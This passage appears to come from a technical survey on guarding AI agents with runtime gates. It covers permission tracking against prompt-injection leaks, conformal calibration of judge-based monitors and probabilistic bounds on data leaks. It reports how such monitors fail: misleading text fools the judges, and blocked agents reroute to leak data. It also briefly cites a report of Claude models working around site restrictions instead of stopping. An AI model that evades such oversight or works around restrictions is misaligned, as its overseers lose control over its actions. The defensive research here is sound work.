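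Anything a language model has read may influence what it writes next, so ChainCaps keeps a shared set of permissions for everything in the model's working context. Once the agent has read the salary file, ChainCaps may stop it from sending out even an email about lunch. Clearing the shared set between tasks reduced wrongly blocked work from 45% to 20% in a group of difficult harmless scenarios. Removing the shared set altogether lowered the attack-blocking rate by seven percentage points.

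A single label such as "confidential" would be too coarse for these rules, because a document might be allowed on the screen and in one internal folder but not in email. With ten kinds of destination, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of permissions, and each would need its own label. ChainCaps needs only a list of ten yes-or-no entries, one for each kind of destination.

The researchers tested five language models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, with three runs of each. Without ChainCaps, 25% to 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With ChainCaps, 0% to 4.8% succeeded, which corresponds to 24 successes in 840 attack runs across all five models. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. For the one model with no successful attacks, the upper limit on the attack success rate is still about 5%. This limit is based on the 56 tasks, not the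 individual runs, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome.

The remaining successful attacks mostly involved effects that ChainCaps could not observe. For example, an agent could write a script for another program to run later, or move data between programs on the command line. ChainCaps checks the calls that pass through it but doesn't record what happens inside those programs. Some attacks that planted instructions in text also succeeded. Closing these gaps would require controls in the operating system or the network.

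The larger weakness is that ChainCaps relies on a developer to describe each tool, including where the tool's data comes from, what it can do and which permissions it passes on. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and allowed all the harmless tasks when it had expert descriptions. With descriptions written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks, and with naive descriptions it blocked only 27.3% and completed half of the harmless tasks. These percentages would fit a sample of as few as 11 attacks, so the exact values are uncertain, but the drop is large.

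ChainCaps' guarantee is binary. It covers only the routes that the software tracks, assumes accurate descriptions, and does not quantify the risk when a description might be wrong. The 4.8% rate comes from one set of tests, and the method does not guarantee that the rate will stay below that elsewhere.

### When one control changes what another approved

Tracking the data does not help if the action changes after approval. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies a purchasing agent with three gates. One checks whether the agent may place an order of a given value, one checks the budget, and one checks the data behind the order. The data gate can also correct the data, for example by replacing an outdated price with a trusted one.

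In one simulated order, the price on record gave a total of 31.06, below the agent's limit of 35.54, so the first gate approved the order. The data gate then corrected the price, which raised the total to 40.02. Both gates worked correctly, but the final order exceeded the limit. In one run of 10,164 orders, running every check once and in parallel led to 239 such violations. Besanson deliberately set the limit between the old and new totals, so the count shows that these violations can happen, but not how often they would happen in a company.

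The remedy is to recalculate the order after a correction and send the final version through all the gates again. Besanson proves that the action then satisfies every gate, and finds no violations in 30 simulated runs. The proof assumes that the corrections settle after one round, that the software updates every value that depends on them, and that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. Two agents that share a budget could break the last assumption. If €100 remains, both could pass the check for a €100 order before either pays.

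The order of corrections can also change the outcome. Suppose the budget is €100 and the agent tries to buy 20 units at a recorded price of €4, but the correct price is €8. If the data gate runs first, it corrects the price, and the budget gate then cuts the order to 12 units for €96. If the budget gate runs first, the cost is €80, so it leaves the quantity unchanged, and the price correction then raises the cost to €160. A final check would stop that order and protect the budget, but the agent would buy nothing instead of 12 units. Besanson found that the order of corrections changed the result for 86 of 243 combinations of inputs.

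Corrections can also spread an error to later steps. The data gate takes its trusted prices from records it has accepted. If it accepts a wrong price that looks plausible, it may later use that price to "correct" a different order. This happened about 15 times per run in a simulation of daily orders. Requiring three consistent readings before a price became trusted cut the average to 0.2. Without that precaution, one miss makes later misses more likely, so the failures are not independent.

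A system with several gates also needs a sound way to combine their decisions. Suppose three gates each give an action a score between 0 and 1, and the system carries out any action with a total of at least 2. An action that one gate rejects with a score of 0 still goes ahead if the other two score it 1. A threshold of 2.5 would block it. In general, a weighted total can override a rejection whenever the threshold is no higher than the sum of all the weights except the smallest. Requiring every gate to approve avoids the problem.

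Computer scientists had studied combinations of monitors well before AI agents. Pinisetty, Pradhan, Roop and colleagues (2021) extend earlier work by Pinisetty and Tripakis on monitors that can hold back actions, in *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited*. Each monitor releases the longest initial part of the action sequence that satisfies its rule. The question is whether several such monitors, one per rule, together enforce all the rules.

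When monitors run one after another, a later monitor can break a rule that an earlier one enforces. Suppose the first monitor releases actions only in complete pairs, a payment followed by its confirmation, and the second releases actions only in groups of three. If the agent submits two pairs, the first monitor releases all four actions. The second releases the first three and holds the last, so the second payment goes out without its confirmation.

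This cannot happen if the first rule permits every beginning of a permitted sequence, as a spending cap does. The second monitor can only cut the sequence short, and the shorter sequence stays within the cap. Pinisetty and colleagues also give a parallel arrangement that releases the waiting actions only when every monitor would release the whole sequence so far. It works for all the rules they consider, which are those a monitor with a fixed, finite memory can check.

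These results do not cover the purchasing agent, because the monitors delay actions but never alter them, so an approval still applies to the action that runs. In Besanson's system, a correction can make the approval out of date. His proof covers only one action at a time and does not address how one order affects the next, which the work on monitors does. An agent that makes corrections over a long plan needs both kinds of result.

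### Four causes of failed composition

Some of these failures would remain even if every judge were perfect. The salary email is one of them, if the rule covers only single calls. Such a rule takes in too little of the trace, and the remedy is to include the history of the calls or the data. Reducing the error rate per step does not help, because the union bound adds up violations of the rule that the gate checks, and no step violates that rule. A chain of 20 steps could have an error rate of 0% at each step and still leak the salaries. ChainCaps' failures with scripts have the same cause, since the missing part of the trace is inside another program.

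Perfect judges would not prevent the purchasing agent's violation either. Its controls invalidate each other's decisions, because a decision that was correct for one version of an order may not be correct for the next. The gates must check the final version, and the developer must set the sequence in which corrections are made.

A better rule does not remove errors by fallible judges. A classifier may overlook personal data in an email, and a careless tool description may leave out a way to send data. For these errors, the developer needs a limit on the probability of a miss. Feedback makes that limit harder to establish, because an agent whose email was blocked may reword it or try another tool. A gate with a complete rule and perfect judges would stop those attempts too, but a fallible judge may miss the reworded email more often than the emails in its tests.

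## A gate calibrated to a chosen risk per episode

Ray gives a statistical method for gates that rely on a fallible judge, since the theorem on exact enforcement does not apply to them. The developer chooses a target for the whole episode, such as a 5% risk of at least one violation, and uses known violations to decide how strict the gate must be. The risk then stays within the target on average, provided the violations the agent proposes in use resemble the known ones. A 20-step episode requires hundreds of known violations, and the resulting gate may block most harmless actions.

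### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Judges usually return a score, for example from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clear violation). The gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold θ. Lowering θ reduces misses but increases false blocks. Plotting the false-block rate against the miss rate gives one form of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Ray uses a simulated judge whose scores follow normal distributions, with an average of 0 for harmless actions, an average of 2.5 for violations, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. These distributions imply the following trade-off:

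| Violations missed | Threshold θ | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.17 | 43% |
| 0.25% | −0.31 | 62% |

This judge is good by the usual measure, the AUC (area under the curve). Its AUC is 96%, which means a random violation has a 96% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless action. But with this judge, a gate that may miss only one violation in 400 has to block most harmless actions.

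A different rule based on the same score would not help. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule blocks the actions whose scores are most likely to come from violations rather than harmless actions. For the simulated judge, that rule is a threshold. Improving the trade-off requires more information, such as the agent's earlier steps or the source of an instruction. More information never makes the best possible rule worse, although a particular judge may use it badly.

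### Choosing the threshold from known violations

A developer doesn't know the true distributions of the scores, so they have to set the threshold from examples. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for this. It extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since the late 1990s.

For a gate, the developer collects n known violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the target miss rate is τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

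k = (n + 1) × τ, rounded down.

If k is 0, no score is low enough, and the gate must block everything.

With 99 known violations and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. Suppose the agent proposes a new violation. If it is exchangeable with the 99 known ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its score has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. The gate misses it only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only reduce the miss rate, because the gate blocks scores equal to the threshold.

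The argument does not depend on the quality of the judge. If the judge assigned scores at random, the gate would still miss only 5% of violations, but it would also block about 95% of harmless actions.

The 5% limit applies to the average risk over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of a polyp that an image model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

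### From one step to twenty

To extend the limit from one step to an episode of H steps, Ray uses the union bound. Let r be the gate's miss rate, the probability that it allows an action given that the action is a violation. The probability of an undetected violation at step t is then

P(the agent proposes a violation at step t) × r ≤ r.

Adding this up over H steps gives an episode risk of at most H × r. If the developer calibrates the gate so that r is at most δ/H on average, the average episode risk is at most H × δ/H = δ.

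For a target δ of 5% over 20 steps, the limit per step is 0.25%. For k to be at least 1, (n + 1) × 0.0025 must be at least 1, so the developer needs at least 399 known violations. With fewer, the method blocks every action, however good the judge is. With exactly 399, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and with the simulated judge the gate would typically block about two thirds of harmless actions. If retries can extend the episode to 80 steps, the limit per step falls to 0.0625% and the developer needs at least 1,599 violations.

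Ray checked the formula in a simulation with 20 steps. With a target of 5%, 4.86% of episodes contained an undetected violation. With a target of 20%, which allows 1% per step, the share was 18.2%, the same as for the standard chain with independent failures. Judging by these numbers, every proposal was a violation, which is why the simulated risk came so close to the limit.

Real agents propose violations less often, so the limit is cautious. If 5% of proposals were violations, a gate that missed 5% of them would keep the episode risk to 20 × 5% × 5% = 5%, and 19 known violations would be enough to calibrate it. But the developer would need a reliable upper bound on how often the agent proposes violations, and an attacker could push the agent past it, whereas Ray's version holds however often violations occur.

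The guarantee holds only on average, which matters more when the sample is barely large enough. With 399 independent examples, there is a 37% chance that the gate's true miss rate is above 0.25%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.75%, which would raise the limit for the episode to 15%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.25%, the developer would need to set the threshold at the lowest of about 1,197 scores. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a related method that comes with a confidence level. The method tests thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive and stops at the first that fails.

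### Calibrating on whole episodes

Ray also gives a version that avoids dividing by H by treating each complete episode as one example, represented by the lowest score among its violations. The gate misses at least one violation in the episode exactly when this score is below the threshold. The developer sorts these lowest scores and applies the same formula with τ = δ. A 5% target then needs only 19 episodes. *ENCP* (2026), a method for robots that follow spoken or written directions, similarly reduces each episode to its worst step. It requires episodes to be exchangeable, but not the steps within them.

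The method needs less data partly because its guarantee is weaker, since it depends on how often violations occur. If none of the 19 episodes contained a violation, the method would let the gate allow everything. The guarantee would still hold on average, because the chance that the next episode is the only bad one among 20 is at most 1 in 20. But the gate would give no protection if someone began to attack the agent. With calibration on violations, the limit would still hold in that case, as long as the new violations resemble the old ones.

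Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also calibrate on whole runs, but their system decides whether to accept an entire run. It gives each step a risk score S between 0 and 1 and combines the scores as

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T),

where T is the number of steps. If the combined score is above the threshold, the system intervenes, for example by asking a person. The steps may depend on each other in any way because the calibration uses only the combined score and whether the run failed.

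In a simulation where document searches and tools became less reliable partway through, the target was to accept a failed run in at most 8% of cases. After the change, a system that checked only the final answer did so in 10.4% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the full method. However, the full method intervened in 68% of all runs, and in 85% of runs in a harder test. A run with an intervention counts as safe in these figures.

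Opoku and Banahene also derive a risk limit for runs that differ from the calibration data. This limit is the target plus L × W, where W measures the difference between the two sets of runs and L caps how much the risk can change per unit of W. In the harder test, their median estimate of L × W, including an allowance for sampling error, was 67.5 percentage points, while the actual rate of accepted failures was 0.3%. The estimate can serve as a warning that conditions have changed, but it is far too loose to use as a risk limit.

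### Tests with 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, counting the 97 ordinary user requests as harmless and the 35 attacker goals as violations. The judges' AUCs ranged from 66% to 86%. For each of 500 random splits, Ray set the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The tests concern single actions, so Ray did not have to divide the target by H.

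At a target of 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything because the calibration sample was too small. Calibration used half of the 35 violations, so n was 17 or 18 and (n + 1) × 5% was 0.9 or 0.95, which rounds down to 0. Even a perfect judge would have produced a gate that blocks everything. Using all 35 violations for calibration would have allowed a real threshold but left none for the test.

At a 10% target, k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest violation score in the half. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests (95% interval 66% to 90%). With so few examples, a single violation that gets a low score from the judge lowers the threshold so far that the gate blocks most harmless requests. At a 20% target, the gate missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that the gate met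 the target. Of the 92 combinations of judge and target, 24 blocked everything, 26 had an upper limit within the target, and 42 had an observed miss rate within the target but an upper limit above it.

The task was difficult partly because the judges saw only the text of each instruction, and some attackers' goals look like ordinary requests unless one knows who made them. Ray therefore built 123 pairs with identical tool calls and text, where the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. Only the user had the authority to give instructions. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108. Knowing the source of an instruction can thus help a great deal, but only if the judge can use that information.

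Calibrated gates can work much better on easier cases. On 60 tool calls that Ray assembled, the gate with the 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4% of violations at a 10% target and blocked only 3% of harmless calls. But false blocks add up over a plan. If they were independent, a plan of 20 harmless steps would run unblocked 54% of the time at a 3% false-block rate, 12% of the time at 10%, and practically never at 78%.

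### When violations in use look different

The guarantee requires the violations the agent proposes in use to be exchangeable with the known ones. Their frequency can change, as long as the judge's scores for them follow the same distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that later steps of a run may follow a different distribution from the steps used for calibration. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates separate thresholds for different parts of a tool call, notes that examples from the same episode may also be correlated. If 399 violations come from only 20 episodes, they may represent far fewer than 399 distinct situations.

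An attacker can break the assumption deliberately by changing the text that the judge reads while leaving the action itself unchanged. Ray describes the effect with a robustness margin η, the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause with a change of limited size, at any threshold. The union bound then gives

risk per episode ≤ δ + H × η, up to a maximum of 100%.

With a 5% target and 20 steps, a margin of just 1% raises the limit to 25%.

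If the developer knows a reliable upper limit for η, they can compensate by setting the gate's target miss rate to δ/H − η per step. With η at 0.1%, the target falls from 0.25% to 0.15%, and the number of known violations needed rises from 399 to 666. The simulated judge would then have to block 68% of harmless actions instead of 62%. If η is 0.25% or more, the per-step target falls to zero or below, and the gate must block everything to meet the 5% target per episode.

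Measured effects are far larger than that. When Ray added one short, fixed piece of misleading text to what the judges read and kept the threshold at the middle of the scale, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. Results for the other three were inconclusive. The effect may be smaller at a stricter, calibrated threshold, but an increase of even 5 percentage points per step would make the 20-step limit meaningless.

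Such a test also shows only that η is at least the measured increase, because another text might produce a larger increase. Compensation requires an upper limit on η, and verifying such a limit is an open problem, according to Ray. This kind of attack does not affect rules that work without the judge, such as the spending cap.

### When a block changes the next proposal

The agent's reaction to a blocked action can invalidate the calibration, even without an attacker. Ray shows this with two systems that behave identically until a gate blocks an action. In both, the agent proposes two actions, the first of which is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every action the same score. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always harmless, so recordings made without a gate look the same for both systems. If the gate blocks the first action, the agent in system A proposes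 a harmless action next, while the agent in system B proposes a violation half the time.

To prevent all violations, the gate must block the first step in both systems. It can then allow the second step in system A but must block it in system B, which doubles the average number of harmless actions it blocks per episode from 0.5 to 1. A developer who used system A's gate in system B would get a violation in half of all episodes, the same rate as with no gate. The developer could not learn this in advance from recordings made without a gate or from judge scores, however many they collected.

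A developer who knew how the agent responds to every decision could compute the best gate. Let p be the probability that the current proposal is a violation, λ the cost of allowing one and w the cost of blocking a harmless action. Let Γ be the extra future cost that a block causes, compared with allowing the action. The best gate blocks when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

If blocked agents tend to try something worse, Γ is positive, and the gate needs stronger evidence before it blocks.

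The best gate may also need a record of what it blocked. In another of Ray's models, the agent makes a second proposal after a block, and this proposal gets the same score in every episode. It is a violation 60% of the time if the first proposal scored high, but 2% if the first scored low. At a 5% risk per episode, the best gate with such a record blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode. The best gate that uses only the current score and step blocks 0.86, and the best gate with one fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

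Calibration on whole episodes also assumes that a stricter gate never makes an episode worse, which can be false. Suppose an assistant proposes a harmless email that scores 70. With a threshold of 80, the email goes out and the task ends. With a stricter threshold of 60, the gate blocks the email, and this leads the assistant to try another route that leaks personal data, which the gate allows because it scores only 50. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the true risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their remedy is to judge each threshold by the worst outcome at that threshold or any stricter one. For an agent that reacts to blocks, this would mean rerunning every calibration episode at many thresholds.

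### Reruns with the gate switched on

To measure feedback, Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes containing a prompt-injection attack, once without a gate and once with each of two gates. Ray fixed the thresholds in advance rather than calibrating them to a risk target, so the measured rates come with no guarantee.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
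| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the stricter gate brought no benefit there. It still blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. These episodes also lower the overall attack rates. In the other 389 episodes, the stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 11.6% to 1.0%. The lighter gate's effect over all episodes was too small to distinguish from chance.

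Ray then reran those 389 episodes and compared the outcomes one by one. 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so it seems to have replaced some attacks with others. Ray takes the attacks that occurred only with a gate as proof of feedback. Some may be due to chance, since the results varied between runs of the same setup. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 without a gate and rose from 4 to 9 with the strict gate. Anthropic described most of the unintended behaviour covered in an October 2026 report on its Claude models as working around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

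Statisticians have begun to extend conformal methods to feedback. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that this is possible in theory for any pattern of dependence, but the general version is impractical to compute. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) covers how to choose a threshold when using it changes the data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) considers systems that affect their own data and that developers retrain until both the behaviour and the data stop changing. For example, a lending rule affects who gets credit and therefore who can default.

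*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives a limit on the average risk of an agent's policy when it moves away from one known to be safe. The method requires knowing how likely the old and new policies are to choose each action, and it assumes that the situations the agent meets stay the same. Because the limit is on average risk, it gives little information about whether a particular action is safe. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that the limit may not hold for a particular calibration set, because results can vary widely between sets.

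A developer can avoid modelling the agent's reactions by fixing the threshold first and then testing complete episodes with the gate on. Fifty-nine independent episodes without a violation are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per episode is at most 5%. The result applies only to the threshold tested, so raising or lowering it requires new episodes.

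## Probabilistic data tracking: bounding leaks when correlations are unknown

Ray's gate compares each score with a threshold and keeps only the decision, so it can discard information that matters later. Suppose an agent reads two messages, and a classifier gives a 45% probability that the first contains confidential business information and a 25% probability that the second does. A gate with a 50% threshold clears both. If the agent then uses both messages to write a request to an outside service, the probability that the request is based on at least one confidential message could be as high as 70%.

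This example comes from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (June 2026), by Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They built a gate that carries the probabilities through the plan. Before data leaves the system, the gate calculates the highest probability of a leak consistent with what the developer knows, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a chosen limit. ChainCaps tracks data in a similar way, but with yes-or-no permissions.

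The 70% is a worst case over all the ways in which the two risks could be related. Mathematicians call such limits Fréchet bounds. For two events with probabilities p and q, they are:

| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | max(0, p + q − 1) | p × q | min(p, q) |
| At least one happens | max(p, q) | p + q − p × q | min(1, p + q) |

The bottom right entry is the union bound. For the two messages, the probability that at least one is confidential is 45% if the second is confidential only when the first is, 58.75% if they are independent, and 70% if they are never both confidential.

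### From tool calls to rules

The method extends FORGE, a yes-or-no gate that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built on Datalog, a rule language originally developed for database queries. A Datalog rule consists of a conclusion followed by its conditions:

```
sensitive(i1) :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
```

This means file i1 is sensitive if file a is sensitive and the redaction tool failed. If a conclusion can hold for several reasons, each reason gets its own rule. One rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition, which lets the gate follow data through any number of steps. Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog partly because its evaluation always finishes with a definite answer, which the gate needs before allowing an action.

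In FORGE, a file is either sensitive or not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead give each starting fact a lower and an upper probability, and assign each command one of five effects. A copy is sensitive if the original is, a merged file if any of its sources is, and a redacted file if the original was and the redaction failed. The other two effects are creating a file that is certainly clean and creating one that is certainly sensitive.

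As the agent works, these rules link every file to its original sources. The risk therefore depends on which data the agent sends out, not on how many steps it takes. If a file has a 1% chance of being sensitive and the agent sends out 20 copies of it, the chance of a leak is still 1%. Adding up the risk of each send would give 20%.

The developer has to decide whether to apply the limit to each file or to the whole episode. A 5% limit on each outgoing file would still allow a total risk of 100% after 20 unrelated files. To limit the risk of the whole episode, the gate must limit the probability that at least one file is sensitive, counting both the files already sent and the proposed one.

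Each use of the redactor also needs its own failure fact, because a single shared fact would mean that the tool fails on every file or on none. If an agent merges ten sensitive files after redacting each one, and the tool fails on 10% of files, a shared fact gives a risk of 10%, but with separate facts the risk could be as high as 100%.

### Where the probabilities come from

To find the redactor's failure rate, the developer runs it on files whose sensitive content is known and counts the failures. With k failures in N independent trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit u is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only α. Solko-Breslin and colleagues write it as

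u = F⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, N − k),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution with the two parameters after the semicolon. Without any failures, the formula reduces to (1 − u)^N = α, the calculation that gave a 1% limit for 299 clean episodes at 95% confidence (α = 5%). With three failures in 300 trials, the limit is about 2.6%.

Each limit has its own chance of being wrong. If a plan uses three tools and the developer has a 95% confidence limit for each, all three limits hold at once with at least 85% confidence. The confidence level reported for the final guarantee should therefore be 85%.

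The probability that a particular file is sensitive usually comes from a classifier, whose scores must be calibrated. For example, about 20% of the files with a score of 20% must be sensitive. The developer can check this by labelling a sample of files with similar scores and applying the same formula.

The labels must be correct too, which is difficult when failures are rare. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested bc2, a tool that removes clues to race from police reports before California prosecutors decide on charges. After redaction, 3.3% of the reports' narratives still contained a name or other detail that the law requires the tool to remove. The audit used a language model to look for missed details, then corrected the results with a sample of human labels, because the model could overlook the same details as the one that did the redaction.

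Prosecutors' offices that used bc2 in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of reports, even though earlier versions had performed worse than the version with the 3.3% rate. The offices may have counted failures differently, but they probably also missed many. A developer who entered 0.7% into the gate could easily understate the risk.

### A leak through four commands

In the paper's main example, an employee asks an agent to redact a.txt, combine it with b.txt and send the result to a supplier. File a.txt has a 90% chance of being sensitive, b.txt has a 20% chance, and the redactor has a 10% chance of failing.

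| Command | When the result is sensitive | If independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact a.txt to make i1.txt | a.txt is sensitive and redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | min(0.9, 0.1) = 10% |
| Merge b.txt and i1.txt into i2.txt | b.txt or i1.txt is sensitive | 0.2 + 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.09 = 27.2% | 0.2 + 0.1 = 30% |
| Copy i2.txt to res.txt | i2.txt is sensitive | 27.2% | 30% |
| Send res.txt to the supplier | res.txt is sensitive, so it leaks | 27.2% | 30% |

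The worst case is a real possibility. Here is how 100 runs could produce it:

| Runs | a.txt sensitive | Redaction fails | b.txt sensitive | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10 | No | No | No | No |

Given the probabilities, a.txt is sensitive in 90 of 100 runs, the redactor fails in 10, and b.txt is sensitive in 20. The leak rate cannot exceed 30%, because every leak requires either a failed redaction or a sensitive b.txt. The leak rate would be lowest, at 20%, if the redactor failed only when a.txt contained nothing sensitive.

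If the company blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more, it would block the file under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the one that assumes independence. The difference of 2.8 percentage points is unlikely to matter much in practice, but assuming independence is far more harmful when several safeguards protect the same data.

### Why a second redaction may not help

Suppose a file is certainly sensitive, the redactor fails on 10% of files, and the limit is 5%. The gate blocks the file after one redaction. The agent then runs the redactor again and resubmits the file. If the gate assumed the two failures were independent, it would calculate a risk of 10% × 10% = 1% and allow the file.

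A redactor that always gives the same output for the same text will miss the same name twice, so the risk is still 10%. A language model may remove the name on a second attempt, but the developer can't assume so without testing. The worst-case calculation therefore gives min(10%, 10%) = 10%, and the file is blocked again.

Wrongly assuming independence is much less serious when any one of several events would cause a leak than when all of them must occur. The worst-case probability that at least one event occurs is at most about 1.6 times the figure calculated under independence, however many events there are. The ratio has no such limit when all the events must occur. For example, three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures were independent, but could do so up to 10% of the time if their failures were correlated.

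*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with invented medical probabilities. A patient with chest pain has a 3% chance of an abnormal heart tracing and a 2% chance of a high level of troponin, a marker of heart damage. If the two findings were independent, the chance of both would be 0.06%. But 90% of these patients with high troponin also have an abnormal tracing, so the chance of both is 1.8%. The probability of heart disease is then between 1.5% and 2.1%, compared with 0.07% under independence.

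Using a different model for the second check doesn't necessarily make the failures independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of them. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one question, but they were all wrong on 51. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

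*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The best redaction tools may therefore be especially likely to fail together, though the exact figures may not apply because redaction is a different task.

If the developer knows something about the dependence, the gate can use it. Suppose the redactor's failures are independent of what the files contain, and a.txt and b.txt come from the same folder, so they tend to be sensitive together. The worst-case leak probability for the four commands is then 27.2% instead of 30%. If either assumption were wrong, the limit would be invalid.

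### The exact program and the faster one

For a longer plan, combining Fréchet bounds step by step can overstate the risk, because it ignores facts that several files share. If an agent merges a file with its own copy, adding the two files' probabilities counts the same risk twice. Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid this by considering all facts together.

Let x be a complete description of one possible world, with a 1 or 0 for every fact, and let μ(x) be the probability of that world. The fact t stands for a leak. The exact worst-case risk R* is the largest possible value of

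Σ μ(x), summed over all worlds x in which t = 1,

subject to the following constraints:

- μ(x) = 0 for any world that breaks a rule, such as one where a file is sensitive but its copy is not.
- For each starting fact f, the total probability of the worlds in which f is true lies between its lower limit ℓ and its upper limit u.
- No probability is negative, and all of them add up to 1.

This is a linear program, because the total and all the constraints are sums of the unknown probabilities. Standard software can solve it exactly, but the number of worlds doubles with each fact. The four commands involve six facts and therefore 64 worlds, and thirty facts would give more than a billion.

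The faster version tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For 30 facts, that is 496 numbers in a symmetric table, or matrix. This is sufficient to express the rules because the researchers first break each rule into steps with at most two inputs. For example, merging 20 files becomes 19 merges of two. If v is the result of a step with inputs u and w, the rules become

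P(v) = P(u and w) for redaction,

P(v) = P(u) + P(w) − P(u and w) for a merge.

The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which means that for any choice of weights w₀ to wₙ, the average of

(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)²

must not be negative. Real probabilities always satisfy this, because a square is never negative. Maximising the risk under such a condition is called semidefinite programming, and the time it takes grows much more slowly than the number of worlds.

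The faster version never gives a lower risk than the exact program, because it maximizes over every probability distribution that the exact program considers. It also admits some tables that no real distribution could produce, so it can overstate the risk and block actions unnecessarily. For example, it accepts three events that each have a probability of 50%, any two of which occur together with a probability of 12.5%. The probability of at least one event would then be at least 3 × 50% − 3 × 12.5% = 112.5%.

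The constraints printed in the paper are looser than necessary because they do not require the probability of a pair of facts to be at least zero and no larger than that of either fact alone. Adding these conditions lowers the maximum for the four commands from about 50% to 30% and doesn't affect the proof, since real probabilities always satisfy them. The software probably includes similar conditions, because it made very few unnecessary blocks in the tests.

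### Tests against the calculated worst case

The researchers used 197 records of command-line work from Intercode, a coding benchmark, and 377 records of agents using tools from ATBench, a safety benchmark. The Intercode tasks did not involve sending data, so the researchers added a command that sent out the final file. They randomly generated the probabilities that files were sensitive and that redactions failed. They excluded tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules in total because the exact program would have been too slow.

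For each record, the correct answer was to block the transfer if the exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. The tests therefore measured how well each method reproduced that calculation, not how many leaks it prevented. Unnecessary blocks lower a method's precision, and missed ones lower its recall. With a limit of 20%, the results were:

| Method | Intercode precision | Intercode recall | ATBench precision | ATBench recall |
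|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling with independent facts | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 88.4% |
| Yes-or-no facts | 98.6% | 71.6% | 100% | 83.5% |

Praline, the program from Wang and colleagues' work on correlated inputs, also calculates a worst case, but it sometimes ran out of time and returned a looser limit. The table gives the yes-or-no method's results at its most favourable threshold.

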